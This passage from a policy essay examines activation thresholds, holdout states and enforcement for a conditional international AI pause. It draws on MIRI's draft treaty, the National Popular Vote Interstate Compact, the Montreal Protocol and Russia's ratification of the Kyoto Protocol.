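The last option is to require only states whose absence would make a pause pointless. So far, a racing state has harmed those that pause only by withholding its own unit of safety. Suppose instead that one racing state also gains a decisive military lead, which lowers each pausing state's payoff by a further 6. The nine would then get −1 by going ahead, so they would walk away. This assumption seems roughly right for the United States and China, and wrong for most other countries. The nine would have reason to walk away even without the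 clause, but the clause makes this clear to the tenth state and ensures that none of the nine starts pausing too early.

The evidence from the test-ban treaty is mixed. Its members have not lowered the threshold in thirty years, so a clause can be hard to change once it is in a treaty. Yet they paid for a worldwide monitoring network even though the treaty is not in force, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. The states that had not ratified got much of what the treaty offered without accepting its legal obligations, although most of them stopped testing too.

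### Closing dates and late joiners

The test-ban treaty has not taken effect, but it cannot lapse either, because it has no closing date. The Montreal Protocol had a target date of 1 January 1989. If the ratifications had come late, it would have taken effect 90 days after the last one it needed. The target date gave governments something to work towards, but missing it would not have released anyone.

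A pause needs a real closing date more than either treaty did, because its terms go out of date so quickly. By one estimate, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit negotiated today would in three years allow models that now take 27 times as much computation. Governments should not become bound in 2030 by a limit they thought safe in 2027. A closing date also forces those that still want a pause to negotiate again, which makes refusing to sign a little riskier.

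If a treaty can take effect without every state, states may hurry to be the first to refuse. Suppose it needs seven of ten states. Once three have convincingly ruled themselves out, the other seven must all sign or lose the pause. McEvoy studied this kind of contest in *Not It* and found that people opted out faster when free-riding paid more. Requiring every state that matters to sign removes the incentive to refuse first, because the pause would not take effect if any of them refused.

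States that join after the start need separate terms. Under the Montreal Protocol, a late joiner had to take on all the obligations then in force, so it could not get a slower schedule by waiting. Developing countries had a ten-year grace period regardless of when they joined. Members also had to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every country eventually joined, which the initial threshold alone could not have achieved.

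### A draft treaty without an activation condition

The most detailed draft agreement for an AI pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary and proposes a halt that could last decades.

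The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Several models that existed in 2025 were trained with more than this, so the draft would do more than stop progress at the frontier. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of older models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. States would also have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because otherwise better methods would gradually make the limits ineffective.

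Any state could join the treaty, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. It could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, and it would appoint the head of the technical body that runs the system from day to day. Only members of the treaty could own large numbers of AI chips or the equipment to make them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound and accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for nuclear non-proliferation.

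The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues refers to the date on which it enters into force, but none of its articles specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify it first. They regard American and Chinese participation as essential and suggest reaching it in stages. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and shared information, then notify each other of large training runs, and then negotiate limits and test inspection methods. The full treaty would take effect only after that. This order is sensible, but it doesn't specify when either government's obligations would begin or what would release one government if the other stopped halfway.

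**Verification.** Members would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether anyone was using the chips for banned training. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. If members suspected a secret site, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But each of these inspections would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. To compensate, each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned.

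Penalties under the draft treaty range from sanctions to sabotage or military strikes on data centres, including those of states that never joined. The treaty has no end date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to leave in order to race would be unlikely to do this willingly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

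### Weighing states by computing power

A treaty like this needs an activation condition that states without frontier models cannot meet alone. The obvious approach is to weight states by computing power, as the ozone treaty weighted them by consumption. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers they could identify, China about 15 percent and everyone else about 10 percent. These figures are rough and no longer current, because the data covered only a fraction of the world's total and dated from March 2025.

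Even so, the figures show why a threshold based on shares would be awkward. The other states could not reach any threshold above 25 percent without the United States, but they could reach one as high as 85 percent without China. The United States could meet Montreal's two thirds or Paris's 55 percent by ratifying alone.

Drafters could set the threshold at 86 percent, but then the start of the pause would depend on measuring countries' shares more precisely than anyone can. If China's true share were 13 percent, the pause could start without it. The parties would also have to decide whether a chip counts for the country where it is located, the country whose company owns it or the country whose developers rent it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and China might not want to declare them.

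Weighting countries by computing power also gives almost no weight to some that matter a lot. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes in a companion post that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that American and Korean firms dominate the memory those chips need. The Netherlands can therefore help determine how many AI chips other countries get, even though it has few of its own.

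Naming the United States and China avoids most of these problems. Both would have to ratify whatever their shares turned out to be, and by the reasoning above, theirs is the absence that would make others withdraw. The chip suppliers are a harder case because a pause might not last without them, but requiring them to ratify too would give each a veto. Since the United States has already persuaded the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports to China, the two powers could probably bring the suppliers in after the pause begins.

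### How much can stay outside

Using a share has another weakness, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside the treaty, not on their fraction of the total. If the world has 10 million H100-equivalents, a treaty covering 99 percent of them still leaves out 100,000. Scher and colleagues give figures for how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the draft's limit. Scaling up those figures gives the time for a training run a hundred times larger, which is closer to the leading models of 2025.

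| H100s outside the treaty | Time to train with 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to train with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |

If the aim is to stop outsiders from training at the larger scale, a few thousand chips in one place might be tolerable but 10,000 would not. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that intelligence agencies could find a data centre of about 10,000 chips, but less confident about smaller ones.

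The tolerable number of chips outside the agreement would shrink as training methods improved. If their efficiency tripled each year, 1,000 chips could do after two years what takes 9,000 today. The MIRI team expects outsiders' chips to wear out and become obsolete, but even if outsiders lost a third of their chips every year, their effective capacity would still double each year. Training methods would probably improve more slowly than that if the best-funded laboratories had stopped working on them. The team thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage.

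How much of the world can stay outside a pause also depends on what the pause is for. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years if the United States and China both stopped and nobody restrained the rest. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. On those estimates, a two-country pause would give him enough time even if every other country stayed out. Scher and colleagues want time for decades of work, so they need controls on chips and research almost everywhere.

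Those controls don't have to be in place on the first day. The MIRI team proposes that members attract other countries by offering access to their computing clusters, and deny chips to those that refuse to join. It also wants the founders to pay for most of the early monitoring so that smaller countries can join more cheaply later. That is reasonable for countries with few chips, but a government with 50,000 would have a good reason to wait if it could get the same offer.

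## The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a large conditional pledge that US states have already written into law. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia have agreed to give their electoral votes to whichever presidential candidate gets the most votes nationwide, but only once the members have enough electoral votes to decide the election. As with the Montreal Protocol, the pledge takes effect when members make up a set share of a total, but in the compact nobody disputes how large each member's share is. The members are still short of the threshold, so none has had to act on the pledge yet.

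### How Americans choose a president

Every four years in November, Americans vote state by state for electors, who choose the president in December. Each state has as many electors as it has representatives and senators in Congress, as Elias explains in *A national popular vote is within reach for 2028*. California has 54, for example, and Vermont has 3. The District of Columbia also has 3, bringing the total to 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.

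The Constitution lets each state appoint its electors "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct." Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state. A candidate with large margins in safe states can therefore win the most votes nationally and still lose, as Al Gore did in 2000 and Hillary Clinton did in 2016, when she led by nearly 3 million votes. Candidates also concentrate on the half dozen swing states that either party could win.

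Abolishing this system would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. The compact's designers wanted to avoid an amendment by using the power state legislatures already have over their own electors. A state that acted alone in giving its electors to the winner of the national popular vote might override its own voters and still not change who became president. A group of states with 270 electors that did so together would always determine the winner.

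### The text, clause by clause

The agreement is 888 words long, according to National Popular Vote, the group that campaigns for it. Under Article I, a state joins by enacting the agreement as a law. Article II requires each member state to hold a statewide popular election for president, so that there are always votes to count.

Under Article III, each member promises that its chief election official will add up the votes for each candidate in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, including those that have not joined. The official then appoints the electors nominated in the member state for the candidate with the largest national total, even if that total is less than half of the votes cast. Members must accept other states' official counts as final. If two candidates tie nationally, each member appoints the electors nominated for the candidate who won that state.

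The Vermont Legislature's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote*, the version in Vermont law, provides that the compact takes effect once states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted it "in substantially the same form" and those laws are in force. But under the last clause of Article III, it governs a given election only if it is in effect in states with a majority of the electoral votes on 20 July of that year.

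The second rule requires a new count of the members' electoral votes before every election. Suppose the members have 272 electoral votes and a state with 4 leaves in June. On 20 July the total is 268, so every remaining member appoints its electors in the old way that year, without repealing anything. A census can have the same effect, because it changes the number of electors each state has. The 2020 census lowered the members' total from 196 to 195.

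A member can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term does not take effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. Terms end on 20 January, so this restriction starts on 20 July, the day of the count. A state can bring the compact below its threshold by leaving in June, but if it tries to leave in August, it remains bound through the election, the electors' meeting and the inauguration.

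The agreement also has a lapse clause, which ends it if the country abolishes the Electoral College. It lacks only one part of a workable pledge, a penalty for a state that breaks its promise, so members would have to rely on the courts.

### Nineteen years of signatures

Maryland became the first member in 2007. The totals below use today's numbers of electors.

| Years | Joined | Members' total |
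|---|---|---|
| 2007–2010 | Maryland, New Jersey, Illinois, Hawaii, Washington, Massachusetts, District of Columbia | 73 |
| 2011–2014 | Vermont, California, Rhode Island, New York | 162 |
| 2018–2019 | Connecticut, Colorado, Delaware, New Mexico, Oregon | 195 |
| 2023–2026 | Minnesota, Maine, Virginia | 222 |

Maine joined in 2024, when its governor let the bill become law without signing it. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Virginia's bill on 13 April 2026, according to *Virginia joins a national effort* (Lopez, 2026). On 4 December, the compact still had 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 it needs, according to *Is this the end of the Electoral College?* (Kaback, 2026).

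No state has left the compact. Opponents in Colorado forced a referendum on the state's membership in November 2020, but voters chose to stay by 52.3 percent to 47.7. Maine's House of Representatives voted in 2025 to withdraw, a year after the state joined, but the repeal did not become law.

Democrats lead all the members. Support used to be broader, and Elias lists Gerald Ford, Bob Dole and Newt Gingrich among the Republicans who backed a national popular vote. America First Policy Institute's *Bill Analysis the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* records that Oklahoma's Senate passed the compact in 2014 and Arizona's House in 2016. Republicans controlled both chambers, but neither state joined. Republicans won both recent elections in which the popular-vote winner lost the Electoral College, so they have an obvious reason to prefer the present system. Minnesota and Virginia both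 joined soon after Democrats took full control of their governments. The compact seems to have grown because of who won state elections, and there is little sign that one state's signature made others more willing to sign.

The midterm elections of November 2026 will give Democrats full control of five more states: Pennsylvania (19 electors), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). If all five joined, the compact's total would be 283. The Associated Press's *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) calculated that Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would need only two of the other three, but with Arizona and Nevada the total would be 268, two short of the required 270, so both Pennsylvania and Michigan would have to join. The new laws would have to be in force by 20 July 2028 to govern that year's election.

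All five are swing states and would lose much of their influence under a national popular vote. Rahmanan (2026), in *America's swing states face a King Lear dilemma*, compares them to King Lear, who divides his realm and expects to stay important. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, supports a national popular vote and thinks the state could still play "a massive role" under one. Nevada's governor-elect, Aaron Ford, initially opposed the compact but now supports it, though a spokesperson said his main focus was the cost of living (Gooding 2026, *Incoming Nevada Governor changes his mind on Electoral College reform*). Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, used to support the compact but in November declined to say whether the state should join.

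Democratic control has not been enough in the past. In 2019 Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed the compact because it could reduce the influence of small states. Michigan's Democrats failed to enact it when they last ran the whole state government, in 2023 and 2024 (Pantazi 2026, *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028*). Most existing members are states that presidential candidates already take for granted, so they had little influence to lose. The compact now needs states that have more influence to lose and whose signatures could bring it into force.

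### Whether Congress must consent

The Constitution's Compact Clause forbids states to enter into "any agreement or compact with another state" without the consent of Congress. Although the clause literally covers every agreement between states, the Supreme Court held in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893) that states need consent mainly for agreements that could increase their political power at the expense of the federal government. Opponents of the popular-vote compact think it still needs consent. Heritage Foundation's *The National Popular Vote* argues that political compacts are the kind that require it, and an agreement about who becomes president is clearly political.

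Supporters reply that choosing electors is a state power, so the members would take nothing from the federal government. State of Elections, a law school blog, relies on *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld a compact that gave its members no powers they didn't already have. Each state could already give its electors to the winner of the national popular vote. Supporters can answer the objection that the compact would harm nonmember states by pointing out that those states would still appoint their own electors and that their citizens' votes would count equally in the national total.

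Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, is not persuaded. In a 2023 post on Election Law Blog, he pointed to two recent unanimous Supreme Court opinions. One described congressional approval as protecting the interests of other states, and the other described the states' power to make compacts as subject to approval, with no exceptions. He concedes that these remarks did not decide either case and would not bind the court, but he expects the literal reading to appeal to a majority of the justices.

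The older precedents probably favor the compact's supporters, but the reasoning in *U.S. Steel* poses a problem for them. The court did not require congressional consent in that case partly because members could leave whenever they liked. Members of the popular-vote compact can't leave with immediate effect between July and January. This restriction makes their promises more reliable, but it also makes the agreement look more like one that Congress has to approve. National Popular Vote is seeking support in Congress anyway. Consent might also help with enforcement, because the Supreme Court held in *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981) that congressional consent can turn a compact into federal law.

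### Whether a state could leave after seeing the result

A member state could be strongly tempted to leave. Suppose all five new states had belonged to the compact in 2016, with today's numbers of electors. Clinton would have had the members' 283 electors and New Hampshire's 4, for a total of 287. But Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, and if the state had left the compact after the election and given him its 19 electors, he would have won with exactly 270 to Clinton's 268.

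John Samples of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this possibility, and National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* gives several replies. The strongest is that the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 requires states to appoint their electors on election day under laws enacted before that day, so a repeal passed afterwards would come too late. National Popular Vote also points to the 2000 election, when Democrats controlled lawmaking in four states that George W. Bush had won. Any one of the four could have made Al Gore president by changing its rules after the vote, if that had been legal. Some legislators in North Carolina and elsewhere discussed doing so, but no state tried.

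The federal law helps less if a state repeals the compact before the election. Suppose polls in September show Pennsylvania favoring one candidate and the country favoring the other. If Pennsylvania repealed the compact then, it would meet the Act's requirement that changes be made before election day. Only the compact's own six-month restriction would prevent the repeal from taking effect in time. Whether that restriction held would depend on whether a legislature can bind itself and its successors through an agreement with other states.

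National Popular Vote argues that the compact can bind a state's legislature, because the Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and courts treat interstate compacts as contracts. Norman Williams, a law professor at Willamette University, questions whether this applies here, since the Constitution gives the choice of electors to each state's legislature and perhaps no earlier agreement can limit that choice. The campaign replies that in *Williams v. Rhodes* (1968) the Supreme Court held that a state's power over electors is subject to the rest of the Constitution. That seems a good answer to the claim that the power is unlimited, but the case was about voters' rights to equal treatment, and no court has applied the rule on contracts to the choice of electors.

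### Whether courts would enforce the promise

The best precedent for enforcement is *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951). Eight states had formed a compact to clean up the Ohio River, and West Virginia's auditor refused to pay the state's $12,250 contribution. The state's highest court held that West Virginia's membership violated the state constitution. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision because one state cannot be the final judge of an agreement it has made with others.

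Cases on the Multistate Tax Compact, which was at issue in *U.S. Steel*, are less encouraging. National Popular Vote cites a 2012 ruling in which a California appeal court stopped the state from overriding that compact with a later law. But the California Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2015, holding unanimously that the tax compact had never been a binding reciprocal agreement, as At the Lectern's *Adoption of the Multistate Tax Compact did not bind California* (2015) reported. Courts in Oregon, Texas and Minnesota had also found it not binding, according to Ryan's *California Supreme Court Holds Multistate Tax Compact is Not Binding*. The commission that ran the compact had described it as advisory.

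The popular-vote compact looks more binding than that. Both California courts used a test from an earlier Supreme Court case, *Northeast Bancorp* (1985), whose factors include whether each state's law depends on action by the others and whether a state may repeal its law on its own. The popular-vote compact takes effect only when enough states have joined, and a member's withdrawal during the election does not take effect immediately. It lacks another common sign of a binding compact, a joint body to run it. Still, making a promise conditional can apparently help turn it into a contract, at least under American law.

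A court would also have to act quickly. In 2028 it would have six weeks between the election on 7 November and the electors' meeting on 19 December. Muller lists disputes that might reach it, including whether members met the deadlines, how to treat counts that outside states release late, and whether votes for one candidate with different running mates in different states should count together. Muller expects that the Supreme Court could not dismiss the states' claims for lack of standing, and would have to settle them, because the parties would be states with an agreement between them.

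In NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026), a Willamette law professor said that relying on 51 separate election administrations would sow discord and distrust. John Koza, the campaign's chairman, replied that every state already issues a certified count and that these only need to be added up. Koza is right about the arithmetic, but a close national result could make every state's count worth disputing, and member states could not order a recount in a state that had not joined.

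### How far the comparison with an AI pause goes

The compact most resembles a conditional AI pause in the period before the compact takes effect. Maryland joined in 2007 and has appointed its electors the old way in the five presidential elections since. A government could likewise enact a pause that applied only once the United States, China and other listed states had done the same, and its companies could keep training AI models in the meantime. When the last state enacted its law, the others would not have to draft one or find a majority to pass it, which could save months in an emergency.

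Countries would probably also join in a similar order. Those without frontier AI companies would be in a position like that of the safe states, and could enact a pause law years before anyone knew what the United States or China would do. That would show that legislatures found the text acceptable, but it would do little to bring the pause closer.

Once the compact's members have 270 electors, they can achieve their whole aim, because no outside state can stop the winner of the national popular vote from becoming president, and the number of electors is fixed between censuses. Members of an AI pause would have no such guarantee after reaching their threshold, because the danger from outsiders could keep growing.

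Keeping the promise is also much easier under the compact than in an AI pause. Each member has to appoint its electors once every four years, on a date everyone knows, and the whole country can see whether it does. States have to keep an AI pause every day, partly in places that outsiders cannot see. As a rough illustration, suppose each party has a 99 percent chance of keeping its word each time it faces the choice, independently of the others. If the five new states joined, the probability that all 24 members of the compact would keep it in a given election would be about 79 percent. If ten states faced the choice monthly during a three-year pause, the probability that none ever broke its word would be less than 3 percent. Good inspections and penalties could make each state more likely to comply, but they would have to cut the 1 percent chance of a breach to a small fraction of that for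 the pause to be likely to last.

American states also have a government above them. The 2022 Act that prevents late changes is a federal law, not part of the compact, and the Supreme Court can rule on a dispute between members even if the losing state objects. The United States and China have no common legislature or court. If they copied the compact's text, they would get the six-month restriction on leaving without the institutions that might make it work.

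The compact is good evidence that legislatures will pass a dormant law. Nineteen jurisdictions have enacted nearly identical texts, and the laws have survived several changes of government and a referendum. But membership has required nothing of them so far. No member has had to appoint electors for a candidate its own voters rejected, so the laws' survival is little evidence of whether members would comply if they had to.

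Even an election under the compact in 2028 might be only a weak test of this. In five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024, the winner of the popular vote also won under the existing rules, and in such a year a state could gain nothing by defecting. A real test would need a member state whose voters chose the national loser and whose electors could still make that candidate president, as Pennsylvania's could have in the 2016 example. In the original ten-state example, by contrast, every state could gain 3 by defecting as soon as the pause began.

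## Holdup by the state that completes the threshold

A state is pivotal if its signature decides whether a pledge reaches its threshold. Economists call it holdup when a pivotal state demands concessions before it signs. If all five of the states that Democrats will soon control join the popular-vote compact, it will clear its threshold by 13 electoral votes. Pennsylvania and Michigan each have more than 13, so either could keep the compact from taking effect by staying out, while none of the other three could do so alone. Pennsylvania has little to ask of compact members such as Maryland, but a government that could start or stop an international AI pause would have a great deal to ask of the other governments.

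### When one party can block

The same calculation works for any threshold based on shares. Suppose all shares sum to 1 and a pledge takes effect once the signers' shares total at least *t*. If a party with share *w* refuses and everyone else signs, the signers' shares total 1 − *w*, so the party can block the pledge alone if *w* is greater than 1 − *t*. With a threshold of two thirds, any party with more than a third can block, and under unanimity every party can.

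Refusals lower the share a party needs in order to block. If parties with a combined share of *r* have already ruled themselves out, any remaining party with a share greater than 1 − *t* − *r* can block. A state can therefore gain a veto just because another state has dropped out.

A veto also becomes more valuable as signatures accumulate. Suppose the ten-state pledge needs all ten signatures, governments decide one after another, and each has a 90 percent chance of signing. A full pause would be worth a total of 54 units to any nine of the states. When the first government decides, there is a 39 percent chance that the other nine will all sign, so its signature is worth about 21 units to them on average. The sixth signature is worth about 35, and the tenth is worth the full 54. Governments that signed early have given up their chance to bargain, unless they can still withdraw.

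Even when a pledge is one signature short, a state can block it only if no other state will sign. If the pledge needs seven signatures and has six, with four governments undecided, and one of the four asks for payment, any of the other three could sign instead. The state asking for payment can block the pledge only once those three have refused.

### What the tenth state can demand

How much the last state can get depends on what the others would do without it.

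| | Pause fails without the tenth state | Nine would pause anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its signature to the other nine | 54 | 9 |
| Its own gain from signing unpaid | 6 | −3 |
| Payments both sides could accept | Up to 54 | 3 to 9 |

If the pause fails without the tenth state, that state can demand up to 54, the whole gain of the other nine. But if it refuses, it loses the 6 it would get from a full pause, so it may settle for less. If the two sides split the total gain of 60 equally, the nine pay the tenth state 24. It ends up with 30, and each of the others has about 3.3 instead of 6. A government will do better than this if it can wait and worse if it badly wants the pause.

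If the other nine states would go ahead without the tenth, its signature adds only 1 unit of safety for each of them, or 9 in total. The tenth state would then need a payment of at least 3 to join, because free-riding gives it 9 and joining gives it 6. A strict unanimity clause removes the need to pay the tenth state but raises the most it can demand from 9 to 54. If everyone expects the nine to drop the clause and renegotiate, the figures are the same as without the clause.

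### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The best-known case of holdup in a treaty is Russia's delay in ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Negotiators adopted it in December 1997. It would take effect 90 days after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. At first no country could block it alone, because none accounted for more than 45 percent of those emissions. After the Bush administration rejected the protocol in March 2001, any other industrialised country with more than 8.9 percent could block it.

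The shares below come from the official table of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention to which the protocol belongs.

| Party | Share of 1990 emissions | Could block at first? | With the US out? | With the US and Australia out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | No | – | – |
| 15 EU members together | 24.2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | 17.4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 8.5% | No | No | Yes |

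The EU was the protocol's main champion, so nobody expected it to use its veto. Japan nearly had one. According to the United Nations treaty record, Japan ratified in June 2002, a few days after the EU members, and Australia did not ratify until December 2007. If Japan had waited until it was sure Australia would stay out, it could have held up the protocol too. By July 2003 the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for about 44 percent of emissions, and without the United States only Russia could bring the total to 55 percent.

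Yet the protocol only required Russia to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about 30 percent with the collapse of Soviet industry. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) reports estimates from 2001 that Russia could earn between $4 billion and $35 billion a year by selling its spare allowances. A 2004 estimate, made after the US withdrawal had reduced demand, was only $150 million to $2 billion. The US withdrawal thus gave Russia a veto and also reduced what it would lose by using it.

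Russia's prime minister announced in September 2002 that the country would ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but it did not do so for another two years. Andrei Illarionov, the president's chief economic adviser, argued publicly that the protocol would force Russia to choose between growth and buying allowances. Most economists who looked at his model disagreed. President Vladimir Putin let the dispute continue and joked that in a warmer world, "We'll need to spend less money on fur coats." Henry and Sundstrom think he kept his intentions unclear so that other governments would offer him something.

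Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). Any member may require an applicant to negotiate a separate agreement with it, and the EU, Russia's largest trading partner, had insisted that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels. In April 2004 an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2004) proposed an exchange: Putin should offer higher gas prices and ratification in return for the EU's agreement on WTO entry. Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, also acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU dropped its demand on gas prices.

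The EU and Russia signed a trade deal on 21 May 2004, which The Economist (2004) called a big win for Russia. The EU had originally wanted Russia's domestic gas prices to match export prices of over $100 per thousand cubic metres, but it accepted $49 to $57 by the end of 2010. Putin told reporters the same day that "The EU has met us halfway in talks over the WTO" (DW, *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*, 2004). He promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol but would not guarantee it (Business Recorder, *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto*, 2004). Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

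### Did the concession cause the ratification?

Neither side formally acknowledged an exchange. Henry and Sundstrom interviewed 14 people in Moscow and Washington and concluded that Putin cared more about rewards in other policy areas and Russia's image abroad than about anything in the protocol itself. In their view, the EU's support on the WTO was the deciding factor. They argue that if image had been his main concern, he would have ratified much earlier. Korppoo (2008), in *Russia and the post-2012 climate regime*, similarly holds that Russia never saw the protocol as an environmental pact and made further demands in return for ratifying it.

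Buchner and Dall'Olio (2004), in *Russia*, instead stress domestic forces, though they too confirm the president's key role. *The EU-Russia Ratification Deal*, written before Russia had ratified, says the summit sped up the process and strengthened the protocol's supporters in Russia, but also created new risks they had not yet recognized.

The timing and Putin's own words strongly suggest that the two issues were linked. It is much less clear that Russia would have refused for good without the trade deal. Some observers thought Putin had favoured ratification all along and was collecting what he could first. Since the protocol cost Russia so little, the safest reading is that the deal led Russia to ratify sooner. How much the EU conceded is also uncertain. According to its summary of the deal, republished by a Dutch website as *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO*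 (2004), the new gas prices were in line with Russia's own energy strategy, so the EU had won little on that point. But the EU might have had to give way anyway to end six years of trade talks. Russia still needed agreements with other WTO members, and the organization did not invite it to join until December 2011, according to Fean's *Russia & WTO Accession*.

Governments also extracted concessions inside the protocol. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, describe how a conference in Marrakesh in 2001 allowed countries to count forests and other carbon sinks towards their targets. The new credits raised the average target from 96.6 percent of 1990 emissions to the equivalent of 101 percent. Countries outside the EU then insisted on larger allowances before they would ratify. In an AI treaty, a pivotal state could likewise ask for a higher limit on training runs, which would make everyone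 less safe.

### Why unanimity gets harder with more parties

If states could bargain freely and enforce their agreements, holdup would affect only how they divide the gains. Under the Coase theorem, parties in that position always reach an efficient outcome, whoever ends up paying. The last state would take its 24 or 54, and the pause would go ahead.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, showed that when everyone must agree and only the parties themselves know what they stand to gain or lose, the probability of reaching an efficient agreement falls to zero as the number of parties grows, provided their values are independent. Suppose each state would either gain 6 from a full pause or lose 2, with equal probability, and only its own government knows which. The average gain is 2, so with many states a pause is almost certainly worthwhile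 overall. States that would lose need a payment of 2 to agree. But a state that would gain can claim it would lose, and among many states a single false claim hardly affects whether the pause goes ahead. Every government therefore asks for 2, and none offers to contribute.

The assumption of independence is too pessimistic for AI. Much of the value of a pause depends on how dangerous the technology is, which is largely the same for everyone. Evidence of danger would therefore raise many governments' estimates of that value together. The harm a pause would do to each country's companies and armed forces is harder for other governments to observe, and a government could exaggerate it more easily.

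Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, found that voluntary bargaining can be inefficient even without hidden information. People first decide whether to join the bargaining, and those who stay out can free-ride on the deal the others make. Outcomes in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. A unanimity clause is meant to stop people from staying out, but it gives everyone a veto. Governments that want many members therefore have to deal with free riders, holdouts, or both.

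### Ways to weaken a holdout

If all the states signed simultaneously, none would be last. Ten states that each demand 54 have only 60 to share, so most of those demands cannot be met, and the obvious compromise is an equal split of 6 each. A state can still threaten not to sign, but the others will not have given up their own bargaining power by signing first. This is an argument against enacting dormant pause laws years ahead, unless legislatures can repeal them freely until the threshold is met.

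Another approach is to set the threshold low enough that no single state is indispensable. After the United States left the Kyoto process, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 63.9 percent of the group's emissions, or 46.5 percent without Russia and 44.4 percent without Russia and Australia. A threshold of 44 percent would have brought the protocol into force by early 2003 without those two countries. This would have done little harm to the climate, because Russia had no cuts to make and its spare allowances let other countries cut less. But the negotiators would have had to guess in 1997 which countries would refuse.

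Lowering a threshold can also just shift the holdup problem to another state. If the ten-state pledge needs nine signatures and one government has opted out, the ninth signature is worth 40 to the eight states that have signed. States also have more reason to refuse early when the pledge can take effect without them. In McEvoy's experiment with groups of ten, an agreement formed in 96 percent of rounds when three people had to join but in only 62 percent when six did, though contributing was also relatively more expensive when six had to join. The participants couldn't pay one another, but a pivotal government could demand more after each early refusal.

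The size of the required majority also affects what members do beforehand. Harstad (2003) found that when a decision needs a large majority, members invest too little in preparing for it because others can hold them up, and when it needs only a small one, they invest too much in getting into the winning coalition. Under a high threshold, a government that had already built inspection systems for a pause would have more to lose if the talks failed, so a holdout could demand more from it.

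Fixing side payments in advance prevents a state from raising its price as the threshold approaches, provided the others stick to the schedule. With 54 units at stake, nine governments might well improve their offer rather than lose the pause. A schedule based on a measure such as national income would be easier to defend than one based on each government's claimed losses. Paying in instalments during the pause would also give the recipient a continuing reason to carry out its commitment after signing. The EU gave Russia its support for WTO entry six months before ratification, and VOA's *Russia, EU Agree on WTO Entry Terms* (2004) quoted a Moscow economist who was surprised that Russia did not have to ratify at once. Even after ratifying, Russia was the last industrialised country to submit a full inventory of its emissions, in early 2007.

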